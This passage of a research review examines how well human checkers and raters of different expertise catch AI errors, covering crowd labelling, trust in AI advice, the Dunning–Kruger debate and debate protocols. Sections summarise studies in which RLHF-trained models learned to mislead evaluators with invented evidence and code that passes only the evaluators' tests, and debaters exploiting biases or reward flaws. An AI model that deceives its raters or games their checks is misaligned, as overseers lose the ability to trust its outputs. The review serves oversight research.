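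Judged by agreement, the suggestions seemed to make the labels much better. GPT-4's measured score also rose, from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the researchers graded it against labels that its suggestions had influenced. The themes had no definitive right answers, so some of the changes may have been improvements. But five people who have seen the same suggestion no longer provide five independent opinions. Voting is good at removing only random mistakes, and *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people make more of those when they work alone and more systematic ones when they review suggested labels.

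AI suggestions can still improve accuracy. Amgad and colleagues compared the labels participants gave with and without them. Pathologists' labels were more consistent across the two conditions (kappa 0.87) than those of medical students and graduates (0.74), so the suggestions seem to have swayed the less expert group more. Yet that group's combined labels became more accurate with suggestions, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Classification of follicular lymphoma* likewise found that pathology residents changed their grades more readily than experts did after seeing a computer's output. The residents' agreement with the reference grades rose from 58.6% to 70.0%, and the experts' rose from 53.8% to 62.5%.

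Neither study's figures separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so they don't show who was better at catching the computer's errors. Few studies make this distinction with labelers at three or more skill levels, and the medical experiments described earlier are the closest substitute.

One way to preserve independence is to let people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that did this and then had an expert settle disagreements between people and the AI. The AI sometimes found examples that people had overlooked, so the project could still benefit from its suggestions.

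### Which mistakes a group can catch

Beck and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the type of mistake matters. They gave 2,784 crowdworkers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures and made some of them wrong. The last column below shows how often a majority of nine people would catch each kind of mistake if they voted independently and were equally likely to notice it.

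| Mistake | Caught by one person | Caught by a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 99% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | 77% | 97% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% | 11% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so what people mostly lacked was an understanding of how to apply them. Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. One figure was correct, but seeing why required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of people accepted it, so a majority vote would almost always have rejected it.

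People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than people who liked it. They also objected to more correct figures, but they were more accurate overall. In a group of only enthusiasts, everyone would therefore probably tend to approve too much, whatever their qualifications. Beck and colleagues recommend measuring attitudes and choosing a varied group.

A group doesn't have to decide by majority. An employer can lower the number of objections needed to hold an output back. Suppose each of nine people catches 31% of the rule-breaking figures and wrongly objects to 10% of good ones. If three objections were enough to send a figure to an expert, the expert would see about 56% of the rule-breaking figures, compared with 11% under majority rule, along with about 5% of the good ones.

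Experts do more good if they decide separately than if they vote with everyone else. Suppose three experts, each with an 80% chance of catching a persuasive mistake, join six people who each have a 40% chance. A majority vote of all nine would be right about 59% of the time, compared with about 90% for a majority vote of the three experts alone.

Crowds are therefore best suited to catching mistakes that anyone can see by looking carefully, such as a wrong digit or a label for a common type of cell. The students in Amgad and colleagues' study were reliable on common cells but much weaker on rare ones. Someone who knows the subject is needed to check for misapplied rules, mistakes on rare cases, and replies that please people while misleading them. That person should check both the outputs that divide the crowd and a random sample of those that everyone accepted, because a mistake that fools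 everyone produces no disagreement.

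## Does the peak in the middle survive closer testing?

The claim that people with a little knowledge of AI trust it most rests mainly on Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment. Part of this peak in trust may come from the statistical analysis. Even if the peak is real, it may matter little for choosing checkers, because it concerns knowledge of AI rather than skill at the task, and switching to an AI's answer isn't the same as missing an error.

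### AI knowledge and task skill can have different curves

Over-trust can peak at moderate AI knowledge and still fall steadily as task skill rises. Horowitz and Kahn's equation includes both patterns. Besides the two terms for AI background, it has a linear term for practice, which lowers the log-odds of switching by 0.044 for each practice round a person got right. The table applies the equation to people with different scores, starting from the 20% switching rate for someone with no AI background and an average practice score.

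| Practice rounds right | No AI background | Background at the peak (0.42) | Highest background anyone had (about 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% | 20% |
| All five | 18% | 23% | 17% |

Switching rises and then falls as AI background grows, but at every level of background, people who did well in the practice rounds switch less often. Someone at the peak who got all five practice rounds right switches about as often as someone with no AI background who got none right.

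The equation assumes that practice scores have a linear effect and that AI background affects everyone in the same way. The table therefore shows only that the two patterns can coexist. Five practice rounds are also a poor test of skill.

The medical studies have the reverse problem, because few of them measured what doctors knew about AI. If older doctors know less about AI and are therefore warier of it, wariness could explain some of the apparent benefit of medical experience. This explanation doesn't fit the Swedish eardrum study very well, though, because the experienced doctors there were also more willing to abandon wrong answers.

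It is also unclear how much the people with a high AI background knew about AI's failures. One of the two quiz questions asked people to pick out true statements about AI, such as "machine learning is a type of AI". The other asked for the main types of machine learning (supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning). Someone could memorise these answers without knowing when an aircraft-recognition system is likely to fail.

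### How much harm did the extra switching do?

Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The peak could therefore reflect more switching to wrong advice, more switching to right advice, or both. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls switching to wrong advice over-reliance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives an example of people relying on an AI more without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The AI priced used cars from photos and written specifications. People followed its advice more when they could see that the two sources led to the same assessment, but the researchers had made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed.

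The objection to counting switches is weaker for the aircraft experiment than elsewhere, because the AI's advice was random and right only half the time. Someone who identifies 70% of aircraft correctly is still right 70% of the time when the AI disagrees, so switching blindly lowers their accuracy. In this setting, extra switching is over-trust unless people are good at choosing when to switch.

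The average person got only 53% of the practice rounds right. If they were equally accurate in the test, switching answers blindly would have lowered their chance of being right from 53% to 47%. People at the peak switched in about five more rounds per hundred than people with no AI background, which would have caused about one extra mistake in 330 rounds. For someone who was right 70% of the time, the same extra switching would cause one extra mistake in 50. The extra switching would therefore do more harm among people who are good at the task, if the peak exists among them at all.

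### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked at wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country data who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's answer against the picture.

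When the AI was wrong, the predicted rate of switching to the AI's answer, from the paper's statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The paper's raw error rates are lower, at 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, because they are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. About half of the advice was wrong, so counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the raw rates.

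The model adjusts for AI background, practice accuracy, attitudes to AI, age and sex, none of which had a detectable effect. The coefficient was 0.069 (standard error 0.116) for AI background and −0.067 (standard error 0.120) for practice accuracy. At first sight, this counts against both the peak and the view that skill protects people.

But the model has only a straight-line term for AI background, so it can't detect a peak. Suppose 10% of people with little AI background follow wrong advice, compared with 20% of people in the middle and 10% of people with a lot of background. If the groups are equally large and evenly spaced, the best straight line through these figures is flat. We would therefore expect a coefficient near zero both if there were a peak like this one and if AI background made no difference.

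The model may also underestimate the benefit of skill. A person can switch to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right, but the model appears to include rounds in which the person was already wrong and the AI agreed. Skilled people start with more right answers, so they have more chances to switch to a wrong one. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, the cadets switched away from roughly 11% of their right answers and the public from 35%, a wider gap than the published one.

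A similar problem affects the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, which was almost the same for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that cadets were no better at accepting good advice. But the public's percentage is a share of 1,592 rounds, which is about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person. So people who were right, saw the AI agree and kept their answer seem to have been counted as rejecting good advice. Cadets may have been better than the public at accepting corrections.

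The cadets' results are also hard to place on the nine-country curve. Cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, compared with 0.25 for the matched public, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this to mean that cadets are closer to good calibration. That makes sense if over-trust peaks near 0.22, as it does in the raw nine-country averages. But the equation fitted to the same data peaks at 0.42, which would put cadets among the people who over-trust AI most. The researchers also changed the index for the cadet study, weighting its parts equally and adding science and engineering degrees, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the nine-country ones.

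Training may explain why cadets made fewer errors, but they also differed from the public in other ways. Of the cadets, 72% were male, compared with 43% of the public, and 59% had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36%. They took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common. They all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the model doesn't adjust for country or year.

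One result does suggest good calibration. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well trained as when told the adviser was still in training, while the matched public made almost no distinction. But in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz calls the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also measured only commission errors, so it can't show whether cadets would notice something the AI had missed.

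### Why a significant squared term doesn't prove a peak

The curves in the nine-country study bend because Horowitz and Kahn's equations include squared terms, all of them statistically significant. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, explains why significant squared terms are weak evidence of a peak. A quadratic curve that rises and flattens must then fall, so if the true relationship rises to a plateau, the curve may show a fall that isn't in the data. In some of Simonsohn's simulations, the usual method wrongly found a peak or trough every time.

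In the invented example below, the more people know about AI, the more often they follow wrong advice. Most of them know little about AI, as in the nine-country sample. The last column gives the values of the best-fitting quadratic curve.

| AI knowledge | Share of people | Actually follow wrong advice | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% | 24% |
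| 3 | 8% | 25% | 27% |
| 4 | 5% | 26% | 27% |
| 5 | 2% | 27% | 23% |

The most knowledgeable people trust AI the most, but the fitted curve shows trust falling at the top. This is because the curve fits the steep rise among the many people at the bottom, and so fits the few at the top badly. An employer who relied on the curve would therefore hire the most trusting people to check AI.

Simonsohn's alternative, published in full as *Two Lines* in 2018, fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. The test finds a peak only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are statistically significant. In the example, the line for levels 0 to 2 rises by 7.6 percentage points per level, but the line for levels 3 to 5 also rises, by one point per level, so the test finds no peak. If the last three figures had been 25%, 20% and 15%, the second line would have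 fallen by five points per level, and the test would have found a peak as long as there were enough people at those levels to rule out chance.

The result can depend on where the first line ends and the second begins, so Simonsohn developed a procedure that chooses the breakpoint to give the weaker line more statistical power. The test also needs standard errors that allow the data to be noisier in some places than others. A reader of Simonsohn's blog found a case where the test produced about 20% false positives without them.

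The mistake still appears in research on AI. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed a survey that seemed to show workers were most creative with moderate AI use. About 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% were near the top. The two-lines test found no significant peak (p = 0.81), and the apparent fall in creativity among the heaviest users disappeared when Simonsohn removed the lightest users.

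In Horowitz and Kahn's data, too, at least three quarters of respondents scored below the point on the AI background index where the fitted curve turns down. The 16% switching rate published for the highest level seems to be for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, close to the highest score anyone got, the equation gives about 19%, only slightly below the 20% for people with no background.

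The peak may still be real, because the raw averages, which don't depend on a fitted curve, also fall after the middle. A two-lines test on the existing data would be an easy way to check whether that fall is more than chance. It would be most useful on the rounds when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

Horowitz and Kahn link their peak to the Dunning–Kruger effect. In one of the original studies of that effect, students who scored around the 12th percentile on a logic test placed themselves, on average, at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice that they lack it. Some critics think the effect is a statistical artifact.

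Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 people are equally skilled, and each correctly expects to get about five out of ten questions right. By luck, some get three and others get seven. Those who got three then seem overconfident, and those who got seven seem underconfident. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of questions to sort people by skill and another to measure their overconfidence.

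*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested 151 university students and graduates. They solved 48 puzzles that measured their skill, then another 90, rating their confidence after each of the 90. Poor performers were rightly less confident than good performers. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern in people's estimates of their overall results came overwhelmingly from differences in the results, not in self-insight. If most people make vague, slightly optimistic guesses about themselves, those guesses will be furthest from the truth for people who do badly.

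The upper and lower limits of a scale can also create the pattern. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, studied 665 students in Moscow who predicted their exam grades out of 100. A student who usually gets 95 can overestimate by only five points but can underestimate by far more, and the reverse is true for a student near zero. A simple model that included these limits but no psychological effects reproduced the pattern almost perfectly.

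*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) replies to a popular version of the criticism, McIntosh and Della Sala's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2022). Dunning cites a study that sorted economics students by their earlier grades, which avoids using the same score twice. The effect was somewhat smaller but still appeared. In another study, 36 of 95 medical students failed a test of resuscitation skills, and only three of the 36 realised they had failed before watching a video of themselves. Dunning also argues that the misjudgments are real and can have consequences, whatever causes them.

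That last argument matters most for anyone hiring checkers, because an employer who asks candidates how good they are will get misleading answers from many of the weakest, whether the cause is poor insight or ordinary optimism. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) similarly argues that people's confidence can stop matching their performance when they get little independent feedback, whichever interpretation of the Dunning–Kruger effect is right.

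If the critics are right, the peak shouldn't go by its famous name, but most of the evidence for it still stands. Horowitz and Kahn didn't compare people's opinions of themselves with their scores, so this kind of regression to the mean can't have produced their result. It also can't explain why Hong's students became overconfident after five minutes of reading, since the researchers assigned them to that group at random.

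### Feeling expert and being expert

People's opinions of their own expertise can affect how they use AI even when those opinions are wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions with help from an AI. Some people got advice every time, while others got none on two of the earlier decisions. They recorded how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

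| | Advice every time | No advice on two earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who felt expert were much less likely to take the AI's advice, but they were more willing to take it if the AI had sometimes given none. When the researchers used the accuracy of people's first answers instead of their self-ratings, accurate and inaccurate people didn't differ significantly in how they reacted to the missing advice. The researchers tested only whether accuracy changed this reaction, so accuracy may still affect whether people take advice in general.

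All the recommendations were sound, so nobody caught an error by rejecting one. In the group that always got advice, people who felt they were experts and had chosen a poor option accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) likewise links overestimating one's competence to relying too little on AI.

A person could easily overrate both their skill at the task and their understanding of AI. Overrating their skill may make them rely on AI too little, while in Horowitz and Kahn's theory, overrating their understanding of AI makes them rely on it too much. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. An employer who chose checkers by self-rated expertise might get people who object more often (a lower criterion, c) but are no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones (the same sensitivity, d′).

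The nine-country index also relies heavily on self-reports, so the peak may be among people who feel fairly familiar with AI rather than people who actually know a moderate amount about it. The curve for quiz scores also peaked, but the quiz had only two questions, too few to separate people into many levels.

### A study that could settle the question

For a decisive study, researchers would have to recruit deliberately at every level of expertise, from complete novices to specialists, since a random sample of the public contains too few people at the top. They would measure task skill with an unaided test, and AI knowledge with a longer quiz about how such systems work and fail. They would also record tool experience and ask people to rate their own expertise, to distinguish how expert people felt from how much they knew.

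Each person would then check the same AI outputs, some with deliberately added errors. The task should be one that novices can attempt but specialists do better, such as checking AI-written answers to questions about common medicines. Some errors should be obvious and others persuasive, and some should be omissions, such as a missing warning about a dangerous drug combination.

The researchers would calculate each group's catch rate and false alarm rate, and use these to calculate its sensitivity and criterion. Before collecting data, they would register a two-lines test of whether the share of missed errors rises and then falls as AI knowledge increases, and another for task skill. If people in the middle missed more errors but their sensitivity was no lower, they would resemble Hugo in the earlier example, who knew enough but objected too rarely.

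A smaller peak takes more people to detect. Suppose each person checks 100 outputs, 20 of them with seeded errors, and the true catch rates of people at the same level of expertise have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With only 20 errors per person, chance raises the standard deviation of the measured rates to about 19 points. A study would then need about 25 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups. It would need about 220 per group to detect a five-point difference, which is about the height of the nine-country peak. The most experienced group in Dratsch's mammography study had five people.

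Even a clear peak wouldn't prove that a little knowledge causes over-trust, because people who choose to learn a little about AI may already have been more trusting. The researchers could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of the novices a one-day course on AI before they start checking. If those novices missed more errors than the others, employers would have good reason to worry about short courses.

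## Do findings about users of AI advice apply to people who judge AI outputs?

Most people in the experiments described so far did a task of their own, such as grading a mammogram, with advice from an AI. Raters, whose judgments developers use to train AI, instead find faults in an AI's answer or pick the better of two answers. The AI may also be better at the subject than they are, whereas many of the medical experiments used AI mistakes that experts working alone could often have avoided. If skill at a task protects people from following wrong AI advice, it should also help raters catch errors, but only while they know enough to recognise them.

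### When raters compare two answers

Having the job of finding faults doesn't always make people readier to object, though it should. The teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' experiment were reviewing the AI's scores, but they objected to only 44% of the planted errors.

Comparing two answers avoids this problem, because the rater has to turn one of them down. Suppose exactly one of the two contains a mistake. In the bell-curve model, the rater rejects whichever answer gives the stronger impression of being wrong. The chance of preferring the sound answer is then

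Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and converts a point on the bell curve back into a percentage. The criterion, c, doesn't appear in the formula. Gita, Hugo and Ines from the earlier example would choose the sound answer 72%, 84% and 90% of the time. Hugo, who caught the fewest errors when they judged answers one at a time, does much better than Gita in comparisons.

So if people in the middle miss errors mainly because they trust AI in general, the peak in over-trust should shrink or disappear when they compare two answers from the same AI. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment can't test this, because people saw only one recommendation at a time. The formula also assumes that one of the answers is sound. If both are wrong, one still gets chosen, and a rater who spots neither mistake may choose based on length or a confident tone.

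### Why a blind spot costs more in training

Raters who keep missing the same kind of error train the AI to make it more often, whereas a user who misses an error suffers from it once.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 hard medical questions. It gets 100 right, makes an obvious mistake in 800, and gives a plausible but wrong dose in the other 100. Raters approve 90% of the right answers and 10% of the obvious mistakes, but they can't spot the wrong doses, so they approve 90% of those too. The developer trains a new version to imitate the approved answers, then repeats the process once.

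| Version | Right answers | Obvious mistakes | Wrong doses | Share of all mistakes that raters catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 80% | 10% | 81% |
| After one round | 35% | 31% | 35% | 48% |
| After two rounds | 48% | 5% | 48% | 17% |

The raters are as good as they were at the start, but training has removed most of the mistakes they can see. The AI has improved and now gets nearly half of the questions right, but the raters approve 86% of its answers, up from 26%, so it looks far better than it is. If they had approved only half of the wrong doses, two rounds would have produced 71% right answers and 22% wrong doses.

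RLHF uses a reward model instead of direct imitation, but it pushes the AI in the same direction. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because approval teaches the AI that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. This favors raters who object readily, although those who also reject many good answers weaken the AI's incentive to answer correctly.

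### How training made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that ordinary training can have this effect on people. They used two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. After the models were trained with RLHF, people approved their work more often, but it was barely more correct.

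The researchers tried two reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

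| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading model learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code, which led evaluators to rely on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

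The evaluators spent about as much time as before on the reading answers and slightly more on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The evaluators in the reading task were also different people from those whose judgments had shaped the reward. So a developer can't assume that a second group of checkers will catch what the raters missed if both groups take the same shortcuts.

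Having some skill at the task didn't prevent the effect. Ten computing and engineering students with Python experience judged the programs, and nine made more errors after the model's training. But Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, and they gave people only three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Professional programmers with more time might have done much better.

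### Judging an AI that knows more than you do

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people knew little about the subjects and the AI was usually right. This situation is closer to a rater's than the one in most experiments on AI advice.

In the first study, 192 people from an online recruitment platform each answered four two-choice questions with help from the chatbot GPT-3.5. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The researchers had recorded the chatbot's answers beforehand and gave each person three questions that it got right and one that it got wrong. People knew that it was usually but not always right. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned the chatbot, and then estimated again. Half first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers.

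People got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot alone got 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

People moved towards the chatbot's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The average shift would take someone who began at 50% to about 69% confidence in a wrong answer, or about 82% in a right one. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's recorded answer was wrong, a catch rate of 38%. They rejected roughly 18% of its right answers. The earlier formulas give a d′ and a c of about 0.6 each, so people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and reluctant to object.

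Even this result slightly overstates their ability to catch errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation, though it had been wrong when the researchers tested it. In another 40, people got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it said, or both. Contradictions are a useful warning sign, but a more capable AI may be wrong without contradicting itself.

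Reading arguments for both answers made people less inclined to follow the chatbot, and they were more accurate when it was wrong. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, and their probability estimates were slightly worse.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

The second study gave people more time, better pay and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects. They estimated the probabilities, read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to check its answer.

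People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%. Each had spent up to 16 hours on research, yet on average they did about as well as someone who copied GPT-4's answers. Ten other people, who searched the internet but saw no AI answer, also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others got 50% and 58%.

Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. People may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if the answer didn't depend on that claim.

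Some of that extra confidence may have been reasonable. Suppose a right answer contains ten true claims, while a wrong one contains nine true claims and one false one. A person who checks five claims at random has a 50% chance of missing the false one. If all five are true, and the AI is right 75% of the time, the chance that its answer is right rises to about 86%, so the person should become more confident, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong.

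A better strategy is to check the claim the answer depends on, but finding that claim takes some knowledge of the subject. GPT-4's list of questions was a poor substitute for that knowledge, because experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert's research.

The study also found that experience in medicine, law or invented languages had no significant effect on people's estimates, but this is weak evidence that task skill makes no difference. Only 16 people reported medical experience, ten reported legal experience and three had learned an invented language. These figures include the ten people who worked without AI. The statistical model also compared each kind of experience with results on all the questions, so a nurse's medical training would have had to improve their answers on contract law and Lojban as well as surgery to have its full effect.

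### Answering what you know and leaving the rest to the AI

An earlier experiment was more hopeful. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to an AI answered difficult questions better than people or the AI did alone. The participants said they had cross-examined the AI and asked it for specific facts, which sounded like real skill at checking.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for some of the gain. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI told them. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

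The number of messages can't prove this, because people probably talk for longer about questions that they and the AI both find hard. The pattern also didn't appear on a reading task, where people with AI help had beaten the AI too. But the strategy would work. Someone who knows the answers to 40% of the questions and copies an AI that is right on 75% of the others will get 85% right without ever catching an error by examining the AI's reasoning.

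The strategy depends on people knowing what they know, so middling knowledge can hurt. Suppose Mona knows nothing about a subject and always accepts the AI's answer. Nils knows a little. He feels sure of his answer to 60% of the questions but is right on only 70% of those. Olga, an expert, also feels sure of her answer to 60% of the questions and is right on 95% of those. Nils and Olga use their own answers when they feel sure and the AI's when they don't.

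| The AI alone | Mona (novice) | Nils (middle) | Olga (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% right | 75% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% right | 90% | 78% | 93% |
| 97% right | 97% | 81% | 96% |

Nils does worst every time. He relies too much on his own judgment, whereas in Horowitz and Kahn's theory, people in the middle over-trust the AI. He would do further damage as a rater, because training would reward the AI for repeating his mistakes.

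Mona's results look respectable only because the AI is good. Her ratings would be useless for training, because a rater who approves everything gives the developer no information. The developer needs a rater who is more accurate than the AI on the questions where they overrule it.

### Today's expert may be tomorrow's middling checker

Olga's results also show that whether someone counts as an expert depends on the AI. She improves on the first AI by 12 percentage points and on the second by three, but she makes the third slightly worse. Her skill is the same in each case, while the third AI is better than she is on the questions where she still trusts herself.

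The example is harsh on experts, because it assumes that Olga ignores the AI's reasoning whenever she feels sure. A real expert could read the AI's answer and realise that it was better than their own. The example also assumes that the AI is equally accurate on every question, but an expert may know most about the questions the AI gets wrong.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test based on conversations about health, suggests that such a change can happen quickly. Physicians read answers from OpenAI's models and tried to write better ones. They improved on answers from the September 2024 models but not on those from the April 2025 models. But writing a better answer is a different task from finding an error, so these physicians may still have been useful as checkers.

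*FindTheFlaws* (2025), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, compared experts with leading AI models of early 2025 on finding errors in answers from several subjects, some sound and some flawed.

| Material | Flawed items the experts caught | Sound items they rejected | How the models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical questions | 44% | 8% | Almost all did better |
| Sentences about surgery (three clinicians voting) | 90% | 9% | About the same |
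| Sentences about law | 82% | 4% | About the same |
| Computer programs | 98% | 1% | The best came close |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 1% | All did clearly worse |

The first row fits the idea that an AI can become more capable than the people who check it. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up, yet they caught fewer than half of the flawed answers. The researchers had chosen questions that an earlier model, GPT-4, mostly got wrong, so the questions were unusually hard.

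Even so, the clinicians could tell right from wrong better than 44% suggests. Their rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.26 and a criterion (c) of about 0.77, close to those of Dong's teaching experts. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, they would have caught about 74% of the flawed answers and rejected about 26% of the sound ones. Part way through, the researchers told the clinicians that the AI had done badly on these questions. One doctor, who answered all of them, then agreed with the official answers 58% of the time, up from 46%, but the others didn't improve. An expert who seems less capable than the AI may therefore be missing errors partly because they accept its answers too readily.

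The other rows show that an AI doesn't overtake everyone at once. The main Lojban expert had worked with the language since 2009, and the models had probably seen little of it in training because few people write about it. The programming experts did well because they could run a program and see whether it worked. Someone who can test an answer can judge it without knowing more than the AI that wrote it. The models in the comparison are now nearly two years old, though, so the Lojban experts may since have lost their lead.

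A rater's rank can therefore change with the subject and the version of the AI. A doctor might be an expert judge of an AI's advice on local hospital practice but a middling judge of its answers about rare diseases. Testing the doctor on known mistakes by the current version can reveal these differences, which years of experience can't show.

### Can a debate help people who know less?

Some researchers hope to help raters who know less than the AI by having two AIs argue for opposite answers. In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may not need to find them alone. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with judges who couldn't read a text that the debaters could. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who had been told to defend one answer, right or wrong.

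Khan and colleagues also varied the strength of the AI adviser. Stronger advisers persuaded judges more often and made them less accurate. This supports the idea that expertise is relative, since the same judge can do worse when the adviser is stronger. But the adviser argued for a wrong answer half of the time, which is a harder test than most raters face.

In those debates, one side could quote the hidden text, which may have helped judges more than the arguing did. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used no hidden texts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and ensured that about half of each group began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but hardly changed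 among people with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is still low for a choice between two answers. The percentages seem to come from a group of 92 people, and with so few people, that result isn't clearly better than guessing. Among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, 74% were right. A developer could therefore use only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard many others.

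Debate also has a weakness similar to the one that Wen found in RLHF. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative styles of argument drew people's verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. An AI trained on such verdicts could learn to argue manipulatively instead of correctly. Still, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debates made an AI less likely to exploit flaws in its reward than ordinary training on an AI's feedback did. To guard against bluffing, the judges in that training are instructed to count a solution as wrong if it relies on an advanced result without proving it.

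None of these experiments compared human novices, intermediates and experts as judges of the same debates. Carro and colleagues recruited only non-experts. Elasky and colleagues varied the judges' ability, but their judges were AI models. In five pairings, a stronger model answered coding or logic problems, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Debate helped in three of the five, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers.

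The judges that benefited from debate included both the best and the worst of the five at solving the problems alone, with success rates of 65% and 12.5%. Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently. But if human judges do the same, a critic that knows little more than they do could make them less careful without telling them much.

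## Choosing raters for training feedback

How expert a rater needs to be depends on what the developer wants to learn from the ratings. A doctor is better than most people at judging whether a chatbot gave the right drug dose, but not at judging whether it should sound cheerful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

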